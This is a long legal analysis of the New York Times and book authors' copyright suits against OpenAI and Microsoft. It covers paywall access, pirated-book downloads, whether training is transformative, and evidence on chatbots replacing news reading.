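The authors could also list the books Anthropic had taken, because the company had downloaded catalogs of the titles and authors in two of the pirate collections. No similar record is publicly known for articles taken from behind the Times's paywall.

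### How the authors and OpenAI treat acquisition

Stein will have to consider the same questions in the book authors' case against OpenAI. The authors and the news publishers are on the same schedule but filed separate motions, as Cader (2026) reported in *Authors, OpenAI File for Summary Judgement In New York Infringement Case*. A ruling for the authors would not automatically decide anything in the Times's case, but Stein would probably reason similarly in both.

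The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that an OpenAI employee downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and that two others later downloaded more. One of those two, Ben Mann, did the same at Anthropic a few years later. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 called the datasets "Books1" and "Books2", although their internal names had been "Libgen1" and "Libgen2". OpenAI deleted the files in the summer of 2022, which the memorandum attributes to legal concerns.

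The authors want Stein to judge the downloads separately from the training, as Alsup did. They compare OpenAI to teenagers who downloaded music in the 2000s to avoid paying for it. They also rely on American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, a 1994 Second Circuit decision that binds Stein. Texaco had let a scientist photocopy journal articles for his files, and the court ruled that the company's research purpose did not by itself excuse the copying.

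Stein decided two of the other cases they cite. In a 2001 case about a BBC broadcast that had used a recording of a song, he observed that someone who makes an unauthorized copy has no need to buy one. In a 2002 music case, he held it against a defendant, under the first factor, that it had exploited copyrighted works without paying the customary price. Neither case was about AI, but they suggest that Stein may be receptive to the argument that OpenAI should have paid for its copies.

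OpenAI replies in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the downloading and the training were one transformative use. It admits that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from LibGen, but says that training was the only reason it downloaded them. It says Anthropic's case is different because there is no evidence that OpenAI wanted a general-purpose library. It also says Alsup's broader remark about piracy is wrong.

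OpenAI's best authority is Authors Guild v. Google, a 2015 Second Circuit decision about Google's searchable database of books. The plaintiffs argued that scanning whole books was not transformative in itself. The judges considered the scanning together with the search tool it made possible, and found fair use. OpenAI also cites Kadrey v. Meta, a California case in which the judge considered Meta's downloads from LibGen in light of the training that followed.

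The Google decision doesn't settle the matter, because Google scanned books lent by libraries and the judges never had to decide what would have happened if the books had come from a pirate site. Texaco isn't a perfect precedent for the authors either. The scientist wanted the photocopies for the same reason people buy journals, to have the articles at hand to read, and OpenAI wanted its books for something else.

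The outcome may depend on whether OpenAI used the books for anything besides training. The authors say it did, though the details are mostly redacted. In a public statement, the Authors Guild (2026) accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trading books with each other "as currency". If Stein agrees that the companies exchanged the books for purposes other than training, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it had a single use for them.

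Neither side has built its argument on bad faith. The authors don't cite NXIVM in their opening brief, and OpenAI cites it only on market harm. The authors' choice makes sense because bad faith would give them only a small advantage on one of the four factors. If they instead persuade Stein that the downloads were a separate use and unfair, they win on the downloads whatever he decides about training.

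### Applying the split to a paywalled article

In the authors' case, OpenAI admits where the books came from and argues that the source doesn't matter. In the news case, it denies bypassing paywalls, so the publishers would first have to prove that it did. If they did, Stein would have to decide what kind of acquisition bypassing a paywall is, and none of the rulings above concerned a paywall.

The publishers want to treat bypassing a paywall as piracy. If an OpenAI engineer had forged a subscriber's login to download articles, the company would have taken for free what the Times sells. Judge Alsup emphasized that Anthropic could have bought the books it pirated, and the Second Circuit similarly noted that the defendants in NXIVM could have paid the fee for the seminars.

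OpenAI could answer that the text came from the Times's own server, whereas a pirate site has no right to give anyone a copy. It could also argue that the Times lost little money. Each book that Anthropic pirated replaced a purchase of that book, but one subscription gives access to thousands of articles. If a subscription cost $25 a month, an engineer who forged a login and took 20,000 articles in a month would have avoided a $25 fee.

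The publishers would say that the relevant price is that of a license for bulk copying, because a reader's subscription doesn't include the right to copy the archive. This seems right to me as far as the purpose of the copying goes, but it assumes that OpenAI needed a license, which OpenAI disputes by claiming fair use.

Paying for a subscription would not have put OpenAI in the same position as Anthropic with its scanned books. Anthropic owned each paperback it bought and could keep it forever, so Alsup saw the scan as a change of format. A subscriber to the Times's website doesn't own a copy of any article. The nearest equivalent would be to buy old newspapers and scan them, which OpenAI could perhaps have done for some older Times articles.

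A breach of website terms is a better comparison if an employee used a real subscription, whether their own or borrowed. The participant who leaked NXIVM's manual had broken a similar promise. The Second Circuit said that breaking an enforceable agreement of this kind isn't itself copyright infringement, but is relevant to bad faith. OpenAI could object that almost every website has terms that restrict copying, and that few people read them. That objection is weaker when someone knowingly looked for a way around a paywall.

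OpenAI's position is strongest if the Times's server sent the full article in response to an ordinary request and relied on a script to hide it. OpenAI would then have deceived nobody, and the article would be hard to call purloined. The publishers could reply that they sent the text so that a browser could display part of it, and did not agree to let anyone store the rest. They would still need to show that someone at OpenAI knew this. An engineer who saw the subscription notice and saved the hidden text knew more than one who ran a crawler over millions of pages without looking at them.

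Knowledge also matters when someone else made the first copy. Ross got the manual secondhand, and the Second Circuit was still willing to count the leak against him if he knew about it. The publishers could make the same argument about articles in Common Crawl's archive. But they would have to show that Common Crawl obtained the articles improperly, which it denies, and that OpenAI knew.

For all of these methods, how OpenAI used the articles could matter more than how it obtained them. If it used them only for training, it can argue that there was a single use, as it does about the LibGen books. If it kept them as a reference collection for its staff, the publishers could argue that it had built a library like Anthropic's.

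### What the message to Brockman adds

On its own, the message about a "hack" can count only slightly against fair use under the first factor in Stein's court. It suggests the kind of knowledge that counted in NXIVM. But the critics in that case had quoted from the leaked manual itself, and no public evidence connects the workaround to OpenAI's training data.

Stein may not need to decide what the message means. He could do what the Second Circuit did, which was to assume bad faith and then ask whether the first factor still favored fair use. If he finds that training is highly transformative, the factor will probably favor OpenAI.

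The message could matter more if the judge finds the training only modestly transformative. Ross was criticizing the manual, and criticism, unlike training a commercial chatbot, is one of the statute's examples of fair use. In a close case, evidence that OpenAI knowingly took articles it could have paid for might tip the first factor toward the publishers, though the judge would still have to weigh the other three.

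To get much further, the publishers would need to show that OpenAI used the workaround to build a dataset. They could then ask Stein to treat taking those articles as a separate, unfair use, since their motion already lists acquisition as its own stage of copying. Even if he agreed, he could still find that training on the articles was fair. OpenAI would then owe damages for copying them from behind the paywall, but not for training on them.

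## Transformative use as the main defense

The unsealed messages would matter most if OpenAI failed to show that training is transformative. The company says training extracts statistical patterns from articles and doesn't republish them. The publishers answer that the resulting products do the same job as a newspaper. *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use* (Whitford, 2026) reports that copyright owners don't deny ChatGPT has many novel uses, but they hope to win the first federal ruling that training a generative model isn't transformative.

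### What pretraining does

OpenAI's September 4 brief in the news cases relies on its brief in the book authors' case for most of the technical detail. There, OpenAI (2026) explains that a model has up to trillions of parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. They start out random, and pretraining adjusts them by repeating a short cycle:

1. The training program picks a random excerpt, such as "drink red wine with".
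2. The model gives each possible next word a probability, for example 35 percent for "chicken" and 20 percent for "beef".
3. The program compares these predictions with the word that actually came next and calculates the error, called the training loss.
4. It changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct word. If the next word was "chicken", the loss is −ln(0.35), or about 1.05. If it was "beef", it is −ln(0.20), or about 1.61.

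OpenAI also sets aside some text that it never trains on, and it evaluates pretraining mainly by how well the model predicts that text. It compares this to giving a student an exam with new questions. A model that had only memorized its training articles would do badly. OpenAI offers this as evidence of its purpose, since the test measures how well the model generalizes rather than how well it repeats its training text.

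OpenAI says the model doesn't store any particular excerpt, but admits that it can memorize passages that appear many times in its training data. Pretraining gives the model no way to distinguish a proverb from a much-quoted paragraph of a copyrighted article. OpenAI therefore removes duplicate text before training, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters some of their answers.

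These safeguards matter because it would be hard to call training transformative if ChatGPT regularly reproduced the articles. OpenAI's expert entered prompts about 710 randomly chosen works from the news cases and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. He then tried to force regurgitation with over 9,400 prompts about 19 works, and got 2.3 percent of their text on average.

The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users. By OpenAI's account, they extracted text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those works. This is good evidence that regurgitation is rare, but a few articles could still have been reproduced almost in full, because the 4.4 percent figure is an average.

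### Why OpenAI calls the purpose new

Journalists write articles for people to read, but OpenAI says it used them to learn patterns of language and facts about the world so that it could build software that writes new text. It relies on two California rulings from June 2025, Bartz and Kadrey, in which judges found training highly transformative. According to Axios, the Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases didn't show that AI outputs competed with their work, and that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead.

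The publishers judge the purpose of training by the products it led to. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses the defendants of using the newspaper's journalism to build "substitutive products". But ChatGPT also writes code, translates and drafts letters. A judge who considers what the models are for in general will probably find a new purpose, but may not if the question is only what they do with news.

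Neither side is entirely consistent about where one use ends and the next begins. OpenAI treats downloading and training as a single use when it defends its copying of pirated books, but it wants the court to consider ChatGPT's answers separately. The publishers divide the copying into five stages, yet they judge training by a product that comes later.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI needed the articles. Under Supreme Court precedent, a new purpose can justify copying if the copying is reasonably necessary to achieve it. According to PayAuthors, the publishers say the defendants' own experts admitted that the models didn't need news to generalize. OpenAI answers that a useful model requires hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. It cites Judge Alsup's reasoning in Bartz that, because training needed so many books, using any one was about as reasonable as using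 any other.

Alsup's approach makes sense for a single article, since almost any author could say that the model would have worked without their article. The publishers have a better argument about news as a category. If the models could have learned language equally well from other text, OpenAI needs another reason for copying millions of news articles.

OpenAI offers a justification from Romanova v. Amilus, a 2025 Second Circuit decision about a photograph. The judges listed justifications that courts had accepted, including copying that provides a valuable public service without giving the public access to the copy. However, the court rejected fair use in Romanova itself.

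Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, makes a different argument for the publishers, whose trade association he runs. OpenAI built its WebText dataset from pages people had chosen to share, and Kint takes this as evidence that it wanted the quality of professional writing. If so, OpenAI would have a harder time claiming that it didn't copy the articles for their expression. But good writing is also useful for learning grammar and facts, so wanting it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to republish it.

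OpenAI also emphasizes that nobody owns facts. When Stein dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim about abridgments, he reasoned that two works aren't substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. That reasoning helps OpenAI defend ChatGPT's summaries, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI could legally copy whole articles for training.

### The publishers' five stages

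The publishers want OpenAI and Microsoft to justify each kind of copying separately.

| Stage | What the publishers object to | OpenAI's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Copying articles into datasets without permission | It gathered a broad range of text to train general models |
| Training | Using whole articles to build products that deliver news | It used them to learn language patterns and facts |
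| Retrieval | Fetching articles to answer users' questions | Browse extracts facts and writes an original answer with links |
| Outputs | Reproducing or closely summarizing articles | Regurgitation is very rare, and facts are free to use |
| Redacted | Apparently the exchange of copies between OpenAI and Microsoft | In the authors' case, it says any sharing of books served the same transformative purpose |

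The description of the fifth stage is Kint's inference from what the redactions leave visible.

One dispute over how OpenAI acquired Times articles involves a license. According to PPC Land, OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes text collections to researchers. The corpus has more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, and its license allowed only noncommercial language education, research and technology development. This is a better-documented example of restricted access than the message to Greg Brockman. But OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on the corpus, so the publishers would have to show what else it did with the articles.

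### Training and retrieval

In its October brief, OpenAI accused the publishers of confusing pretraining with Browse, according to PayAuthors. A model can't learn about events from training data that ends before they happen. ChatGPT needed current web pages to answer a user who asked on September 26, 2024 when Hurricane Helene would make landfall.

Distinguishing training from retrieval helps OpenAI defend training, because ChatGPT competes with the day's news mainly through retrieval. It also makes retrieval harder to defend, because ChatGPT's answer can serve the same purpose as the article. For example, an article about a hurricane and ChatGPT's answer both tell readers when the storm will arrive.

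OpenAI calls Browse an interactive research tool. It says users don't see the excerpts Browse passes to the model, and that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. It also cites a 2003 case about property tax data, in which a federal appeals court in Chicago said a company could copy a protected work to extract the facts in it.

The publishers point to tools that other people built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". Another, "Article Reader", offered summaries of paywalled articles to users who supplied a web address. The names don't prove that the tools worked. Still, the tools are more relevant to the purpose of OpenAI's products than the exchange with Brockman, because they concern what users could do with the technology.

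### The binding cases in New York

Four decisions will probably guide Stein's analysis. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), Google had scanned millions of books to make them searchable. The Second Circuit found fair use because the search tool gave people information about the books, and its three-line snippets showed too little text to replace them. The plaintiffs' researchers pieced together only 16 percent of a book from snippets.

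In Fox News v. TVEyes (2018), TVEyes, a media-monitoring company, had recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search them and watch an unlimited number of clips. The Second Circuit considered this somewhat transformative but not fair use, because TVEyes let clients watch nearly everything Fox broadcast and did not pay Fox for it.

Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023) concerned a silkscreen portrait of Prince that Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. His foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Supreme Court decided the first fair use factor for Goldsmith because both images were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, and Warhol's new style wasn't enough to justify the copying.

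In Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), a nonprofit library had scanned print books and lent the digital copies free. The Second Circuit rejected its fair use defense because the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' own editions, which was to let people read the books in full.

Training resembles Google's book scanning more than it resembles what TVEyes and the Internet Archive did, and both of them lost in the Second Circuit. Those two services gave people the works themselves, which ChatGPT rarely does. But Google's tool helped people find books, whereas ChatGPT can answer a question so completely that the user never looks for an article.

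*Warhol* is the publishers' best Supreme Court precedent, and Kint says they begin their argument with it. It lets them argue that new technology doesn't make a use transformative if the product serves the same purpose as the original. But the justices ruled only on the magazine license, not on Warhol's creation of the portraits. OpenAI can use that distinction to ask Stein to judge training separately from answers about the news.

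### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit, the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use, ruled for the copyright owner, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. On September 29, 2026, it upheld a partial victory for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, over the startup Ross Intelligence.

Ross had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. It learned which passages best answered a question from about 25,000 memos written by contractors, each pairing a question with four to six passages of varying relevance. The contractors wrote the questions using thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes.

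Like OpenAI's models, Ross's system learned patterns from text. Its answers contained only passages from judges' opinions, not the headnotes. Ross still lost *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, in which Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". The ruling is a serious problem for any argument that training is transformative simply because it extracts patterns and the copied text stays hidden.

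OpenAI says its case is different. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's AI didn't generate text, that headnotes are not very creative, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. The difference in creativity favors the news publishers, because their articles usually contain more original expression than a headnote.

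Direct competition is the more important difference. Ross conceded in June that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. ChatGPT has many more uses than a legal search engine, so the publishers can't make the same comparison as easily, though it is more convincing for Browse than for training.

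Advocates for each side read the ruling differently. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, presents it as a warning to companies such as OpenAI. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, which supports OpenAI on fair use, calls the decision a disservice to the doctrine. It also says the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

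Stein doesn't have to follow the decision, because the Third Circuit's rulings don't bind courts in New York. But it gives the publishers an appellate decision to cite against two trial court rulings from California.

### What the Justice Department argues

The federal government supports OpenAI on training. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) calls training "extraordinarily transformative" because its purpose is to build an interactive model, not to inform or entertain readers. It compares training to Google's copying of Java code, which the Supreme Court found fair in 2021 because it let programmers use their existing skills to create new software. The statement is dated September 1, although press reports gave September 3 as the filing date.

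The department's other reasons are about policy. It argues that AI helps national security and scientific research, and that mandatory licensing could leave only the largest technology companies able to afford training. It also says license fees would mostly benefit established news organizations because they have published so much.

The department's legal argument depends on treating training and later outputs as separate uses. It says that if they were one use, Joan Didion would have owed Ernest Hemingway damages every time she published something, because she had typed out his stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. The example shows why learning from a work differs from republishing it. It helps less with judging the scale of the copying, or whether a commercial product trained on news serves the same purpose as news.

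This approach could weaken OpenAI's argument that downloading and training were one use. The department lists collecting data, training on it and answering users as separate stages that may raise different legal issues, and it addresses only training. OpenAI relies on the Google Books case, but the department points out that the judges there analyzed searches, snippets and library downloads separately.

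The department doesn't say whether OpenAI bypassed a paywall or what should happen if it did. It mentions paywalls only in a footnote, where it says that publishers can sell AI companies specialized access to "pay-walled" and other content whether or not training is fair use. The footnote is consistent with treating access and training as separate issues, but it isn't an argument that unlawful access defeats fair use.

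The department does not defend every answer ChatGPT gives. It accepts that reconstructing and distributing an original work may not be transformative. It also takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible.

Stein doesn't have to defer to any of this. The department tells him not to defer to the US Copyright Office, which in 2025 took a view of market harm more favorable to copyright owners, and he can treat the department's interpretation the same way. Shortly before Ross lost, it had brought the statement to the Third Circuit's attention, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

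### Friend-of-the-court briefs

The outsiders whose briefs OpenAI excerpted support it for various reasons. According to Rijo, they include the American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, several law professors and Khosla Ventures, an investor in OpenAI. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate".

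Law professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman also wrote a brief for the case. OpenAI's selection doesn't include it, but that alone doesn't show which side they took.

The Wikimedia Foundation's position is that training was probably fair but retrieval probably wasn't. This may be more useful to Stein than another brief defending everything OpenAI does, because it would let him accept OpenAI's account of pretraining without accepting that fetching an article and repeating its contents serves a new purpose.

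### Whether an internal message can change the purpose

Courts judge the purpose of a use objectively, so a damaging message can't turn one kind of use into another. If an executive wrote that he wanted to destroy newspapers, and his company then trained a spelling checker on their articles, the purpose of the use would still be to check spelling.

Messages can still help a judge work out what a company was doing, as Anthropic's messages helped Judge Alsup. OpenAI relies on old research papers and its employees' testimony to show that it wanted its models to generalize, so it can hardly object in principle when the publishers quote other employees.

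In the Ross decision, Montgomery-Reeves mentioned that the startup's executives hoped it would replace Westlaw. But she also cited evidence about what the company sold: advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw, similar prices and law firms that had switched.

The message about a "hack" doesn't similarly help the publishers, because it concerns how someone could get an article, not what a model would do with it. Brockman's remark that the models were "excellent at news" is more relevant to purpose, but a general model can be excellent at news and many other things.

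Nick Turley's remark that AI products were "largely substitutive" is closer to the evidence in Ross, although he was describing the products' effect on publishers, not OpenAI's reason for training. If Stein judges training by the finished product, as the publishers want, the remark could count against OpenAI on the first factor. If he considers training by itself, as the Justice Department wants, the remark would be weak evidence of the purpose of training and would matter more to retrieval.

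## Evidence that chatbots replace news reading

Nick Turley's remark about substitution matters most under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the copying's effect on the "potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". The publishers have damaging statements from OpenAI and Microsoft, and Microsoft data showing that people click through to news sites far less often from its Copilot chatbot than from Bing. OpenAI has a study that found no loss of visits, and it also argues that losing readers who only wanted the facts doesn't count as harm under copyright law.

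### Three kinds of market harm

Substitution is the most familiar kind of harm to publishers. If ChatGPT gives someone most of an article, that person has less reason to open it or pay for a subscription.

The law is less clear when the answer contains only facts from the article. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit imagined a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio, finds it in a snippet, and doesn't buy the biography. The judges said this lost sale doesn't count, because the biographer doesn't own the date. They also required a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market, so a few lost sales weren't enough. OpenAI relies heavily on both points. The publishers can answer that a full summary is much more useful than a three-line snippet and may also follow the article's wording and structure.

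The second kind of harm is the loss of license fees that an AI company would have paid for permission to copy. The third is market dilution, in which large numbers of AI-made works compete with human ones, even if none copies a particular original.

Courts also ask what would happen if many others did what the defendant did. This helps the publishers, because copying across the industry could cost them a great deal even if one company's copying costs them little.

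### Kadrey v. Meta

The leading decision on dilution is Kadrey v. Meta, which the copyright owners lost. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Meta on June 25, 2025, two days after Judge Alsup's decision in Bartz. He found training highly transformative but thought market harm mattered more.

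The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract text and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any one book. Chhabria considered this far too little to replace a book. The authors also said they had lost fees for licensing their books as training data. He rejected that argument as circular, because every defendant who claims fair use has avoided paying a fee.

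Chhabria thought dilution would have been a much better argument. A person with a language model can produce competing books in a tiny fraction of the time an author needs to write one, and readers who buy those books may not buy the authors'. He doubted this would hurt famous writers much, but he thought large numbers of AI-made romances or spy novels could keep new writers from finding readers. For that reason, he thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

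The authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it, while Meta's expert found no effect on their sales. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but once it had produced evidence, the authors needed more than speculation to get to trial. Chhabria stressed that his decision covered only these thirteen authors and didn't mean that Meta's training was lawful.

Alsup had rejected dilution altogether. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well might lead to competing books. Chhabria found this a poor comparison because no pupil can generate countless works with almost no effort.

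According to PPC Land, the news publishers quote Chhabria's observation that markets for news articles may be especially vulnerable to indirect competition. But he wasn't deciding a news case, and Judge Stein doesn't have to follow him. OpenAI can cite NXIVM, a Second Circuit decision that does bind Stein. The court said that what matters is the effect of using the plaintiff's expression, "not the effect of defendants' work as a whole". That is hard to reconcile with a theory of harm from works that don't copy anyone's expression.

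The publishers also risk repeating the authors' mistake. OpenAI says they have criticized its economist's study but have not produced their own empirical analysis to show that ChatGPT reduced their traffic.

### What Turley, Hecht and Nadella said

Some reports combine Turley's remarks. Katz, for example, put "existential threat" and "largely substitutive" in one sentence without dates. The dates come from *OpenAI ve Microsoft çalışanları, tarihin en büyük emek hırsızlığından endişeli* (2026), Gazete Oksijen's Turkish translation of a New York Times article.

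| Speaker | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT | June 2023 | AI was an "existential threat" to publishers |
| Nick Turley | February 2024 | AI products would become "more and more substitutive as they get better" |
| Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science | 2023 | Millions of people would see the copying as an "astonishing theft" |
| Brent Hecht | Not reported | It was perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history" |
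| Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive | Not reported | Chatbots give people information without their "needing to go to the underlying source" |

Turley's statement that the products "are largely substitutive, period" probably also dates from February 2024. Davies and Guaglione quote him as writing it alongside the prediction that the products would become more substitutive.

The later date makes the remark more damaging. If Turley had made it in June 2023, when ChatGPT was seven months old, he could have been speculating about where it might lead. By February 2024, OpenAI had brought back Browse, and the Times had sued two months earlier. Turley, as head of ChatGPT, was by that point describing what the products already did.

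The published quotations don't show what Turley thought the products replaced, and he gave no figures. If he meant that people who get an answer from ChatGPT often don't visit a news site, he was describing a real loss for publishers. But OpenAI would say this loss comes only from its use of facts. Because the remark is ambiguous, it is better evidence for denying summary judgment to OpenAI than for granting summary judgment to the publishers.

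Hecht's remarks made more headlines but are less useful as evidence about the market. Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, notes that the publishers' brief opens with both of Hecht's remarks about theft. TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft"* (2026) adds that Hecht thought winning the case might require the companies to "make a complete mockery of the idea of fair use". These are opinions about fairness and law, and Stein will decide the legal questions himself.

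Microsoft told the court that Hecht had no decision-making role. A company spokesperson also said his comments were one employee's view, not a legal analysis or the company's position, according to Colliander (2026), in *Microsoftchef internt*. That is a reasonable answer to the theft remarks, but it would be less persuasive if Hecht had been reporting data on readers, because a researcher can be right about data without making company decisions.

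The "doom loop" is more relevant to market harm. Constantin attributes the phrase to another Microsoft document without naming its author, and Davies and Guaglione attribute it only to a Microsoft executive, so it isn't clear that Hecht wrote it. According to the document, Microsoft's AI content strategy would damage both the web and Microsoft's own models. This seems to be because chatbots take visitors from the sites that supply their information, so those sites earn less and publish less, which leaves the chatbots with less good material to use. AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* (2026) quotes an unnamed executive who made much the same point, calling language models "a product that destroys its supply chain".

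These warnings support the publishers' account of where the industry is heading. But they concern the web in general, not any of the 10.8 million articles in the case. They also come from Microsoft, so the publishers can't automatically use them as admissions by OpenAI.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified under oath that getting information on an AI platform "has substituted" for going to its source, and Microsoft can't dismiss him as someone without authority. Microsoft replied that his testimony concerned broad principles and was entirely consistent with its position, Colliander reports. Danielle Coffey, head of the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, thinks the testimony strengthens the Times's case, according to Abu-Fadel. It confirms that people can skip the source, but Nadella spoke of "information", and Microsoft can argue that giving people information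 is lawful.

### The drop in clicks from Bing to Copilot

A click-through rate is the share of times people click a link when it is shown to them. Microsoft compared the rates for links to the Times and Daily News sites in Bing search and in Copilot. The rates were 83 to 93 percent lower in Copilot.

Suppose Bing shows a link to a Times article 1,000 times and people click it 100 times, a 10 percent rate made up for this example. If Copilot shows the link equally often, the Times gets between 7 and 17 clicks.

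| | Bing | Copilot, 83 percent lower | Copilot, 93 percent lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the link appears | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Click-through rate | 10% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Clicks | 100 | 17 | 7 |

Constantin gives the largest drop as 94 percent. The data also covered Ziff Davis's sites, according to PPC Land, which may explain the difference.

The drop is so large that Copilot would have to show links to the Times about 6 to 14 times as often as Bing does to send it as many clicks. But the comparison doesn't show that Copilot caused the whole drop, because people use the two products for different things. Someone who types "new york times" into Bing wants to visit the newspaper's website and will probably click on the first link, while someone who asks Copilot to explain a new tax may never have intended to read a newspaper. A small citation under an answer is also easier to overlook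 than a headline in a list of results.

An experiment that randomly assigned people to one product or the other would remove much of this problem. PPC Land mentions a randomized study in which Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent. That is a large drop, though less than half of the one Microsoft recorded. It suggests that AI answers do reduce visits, but Google's summaries appear alongside ordinary results and may have a smaller effect than a chatbot.

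A large drop in the click-through rate can also mean a small drop in total traffic. If a tenth of Bing searches moved to Copilot and everything else stayed the same, the Times would lose between 8.3 and 9.3 percent of its clicks from Microsoft. Its total traffic would fall by much less, since most of its readers don't come from Bing.

Citing the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, the publishers also say that in June 2025 OpenAI collected 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a site. Google's ratio was 18 to 1, up from 2 to 1 in 2015. This is good evidence that OpenAI sends websites few visitors in return for their pages, but weak evidence that its chatbot replaces news reading. A company that collects pages to train a model will have a high ratio even if its chatbot takes no readers from anyone.

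Microsoft's click data mainly concern retrieval, since Copilot was answering questions with links to current web pages. Even if Stein accepts that retrieval draws readers away from publishers, he could still find that training on their older articles did not reduce their readership.

### OpenAI's evidence that readers haven't left

OpenAI hired Avi Goldfarb, an economist, to study whether people visited the publishers' websites less after they started using ChatGPT. He used data on individual users and found no impact. He had too little individual data for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic and again found no impact.

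Following individuals is better than comparing a newspaper's traffic before and after ChatGPT's release, because traffic also rises and falls with elections, wars and Google's search rankings. But people may start using ChatGPT at a time when they are reading more about everything, which could hide a decline in news reading. Large month-to-month variation in visits can also hide a small effect. The publishers have criticized the analysis, but the public accounts don't give enough detail to judge whether it has these weaknesses.

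The study also concerns visits, not subscriptions or licensing deals. A reader might cancel a Times subscription because ChatGPT can summarize the articles behind the paywall, yet still visit the site as often as before. A publisher could also lose a licensing deal without losing visitors.

OpenAI points to the publishers' growth too. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and OpenAI says the newspaper is on pace to reach 15 million by the end of 2027. The Times's digital advertising revenue rose 20.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5 percent in 2025, and the company didn't name generative AI as a material risk in its annual report. But in August 2026, it wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell.

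The Times's subscriber growth makes it harder to believe that ChatGPT has already done the newspaper great damage, but it doesn't show how many subscribers the Times would have had without ChatGPT. If the Times had lost 100,000 subscribers to ChatGPT and gained a million for other reasons, it would still have reported a record number.

OpenAI has to prove its fair use defense. It has offered a study and financial results, which is more than the publishers appear to have offered on ChatGPT's effect on their traffic. But the publishers don't have to prove how much they lost to survive this stage of the case. They need enough evidence for a reasonable jury to doubt OpenAI's account, and Turley's message may help.

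OpenAI also points out that two-thirds of the Times's works in the suit date from before 1981. Few people would cancel a subscription because ChatGPT was trained on a 1965 article. The fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the copied works, so harm to the market for new articles doesn't automatically count. This argument is strong for training on the archive but doesn't help much with retrieval, because Browse searches for recent articles while people still want to read them.

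### What the chat samples can show

OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million, which is still very low.

The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the agreed sample. This could matter only if the missing conversations were very unusual. If the 2 million replaced conversations had ten times as much regurgitation as the rest, the original sample would have contained about 46 cases instead of 24, or 2.3 per million.

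A more serious limitation is that most conversations have nothing to do with news, such as requests to fix code, and including them makes the rate look smaller. A rate for conversations about news would be more useful. If 1 percent of the sample concerned the publishers' stories, which is only an assumption, the 24 cases would amount to one in about 8,300 relevant conversations.

The count also leaves out paraphrased articles. Researchers could help fill this gap by using the logs to measure how often users asked about the news and how closely the answers followed particular articles. Even then, the logs wouldn't show what users would have read without ChatGPT.

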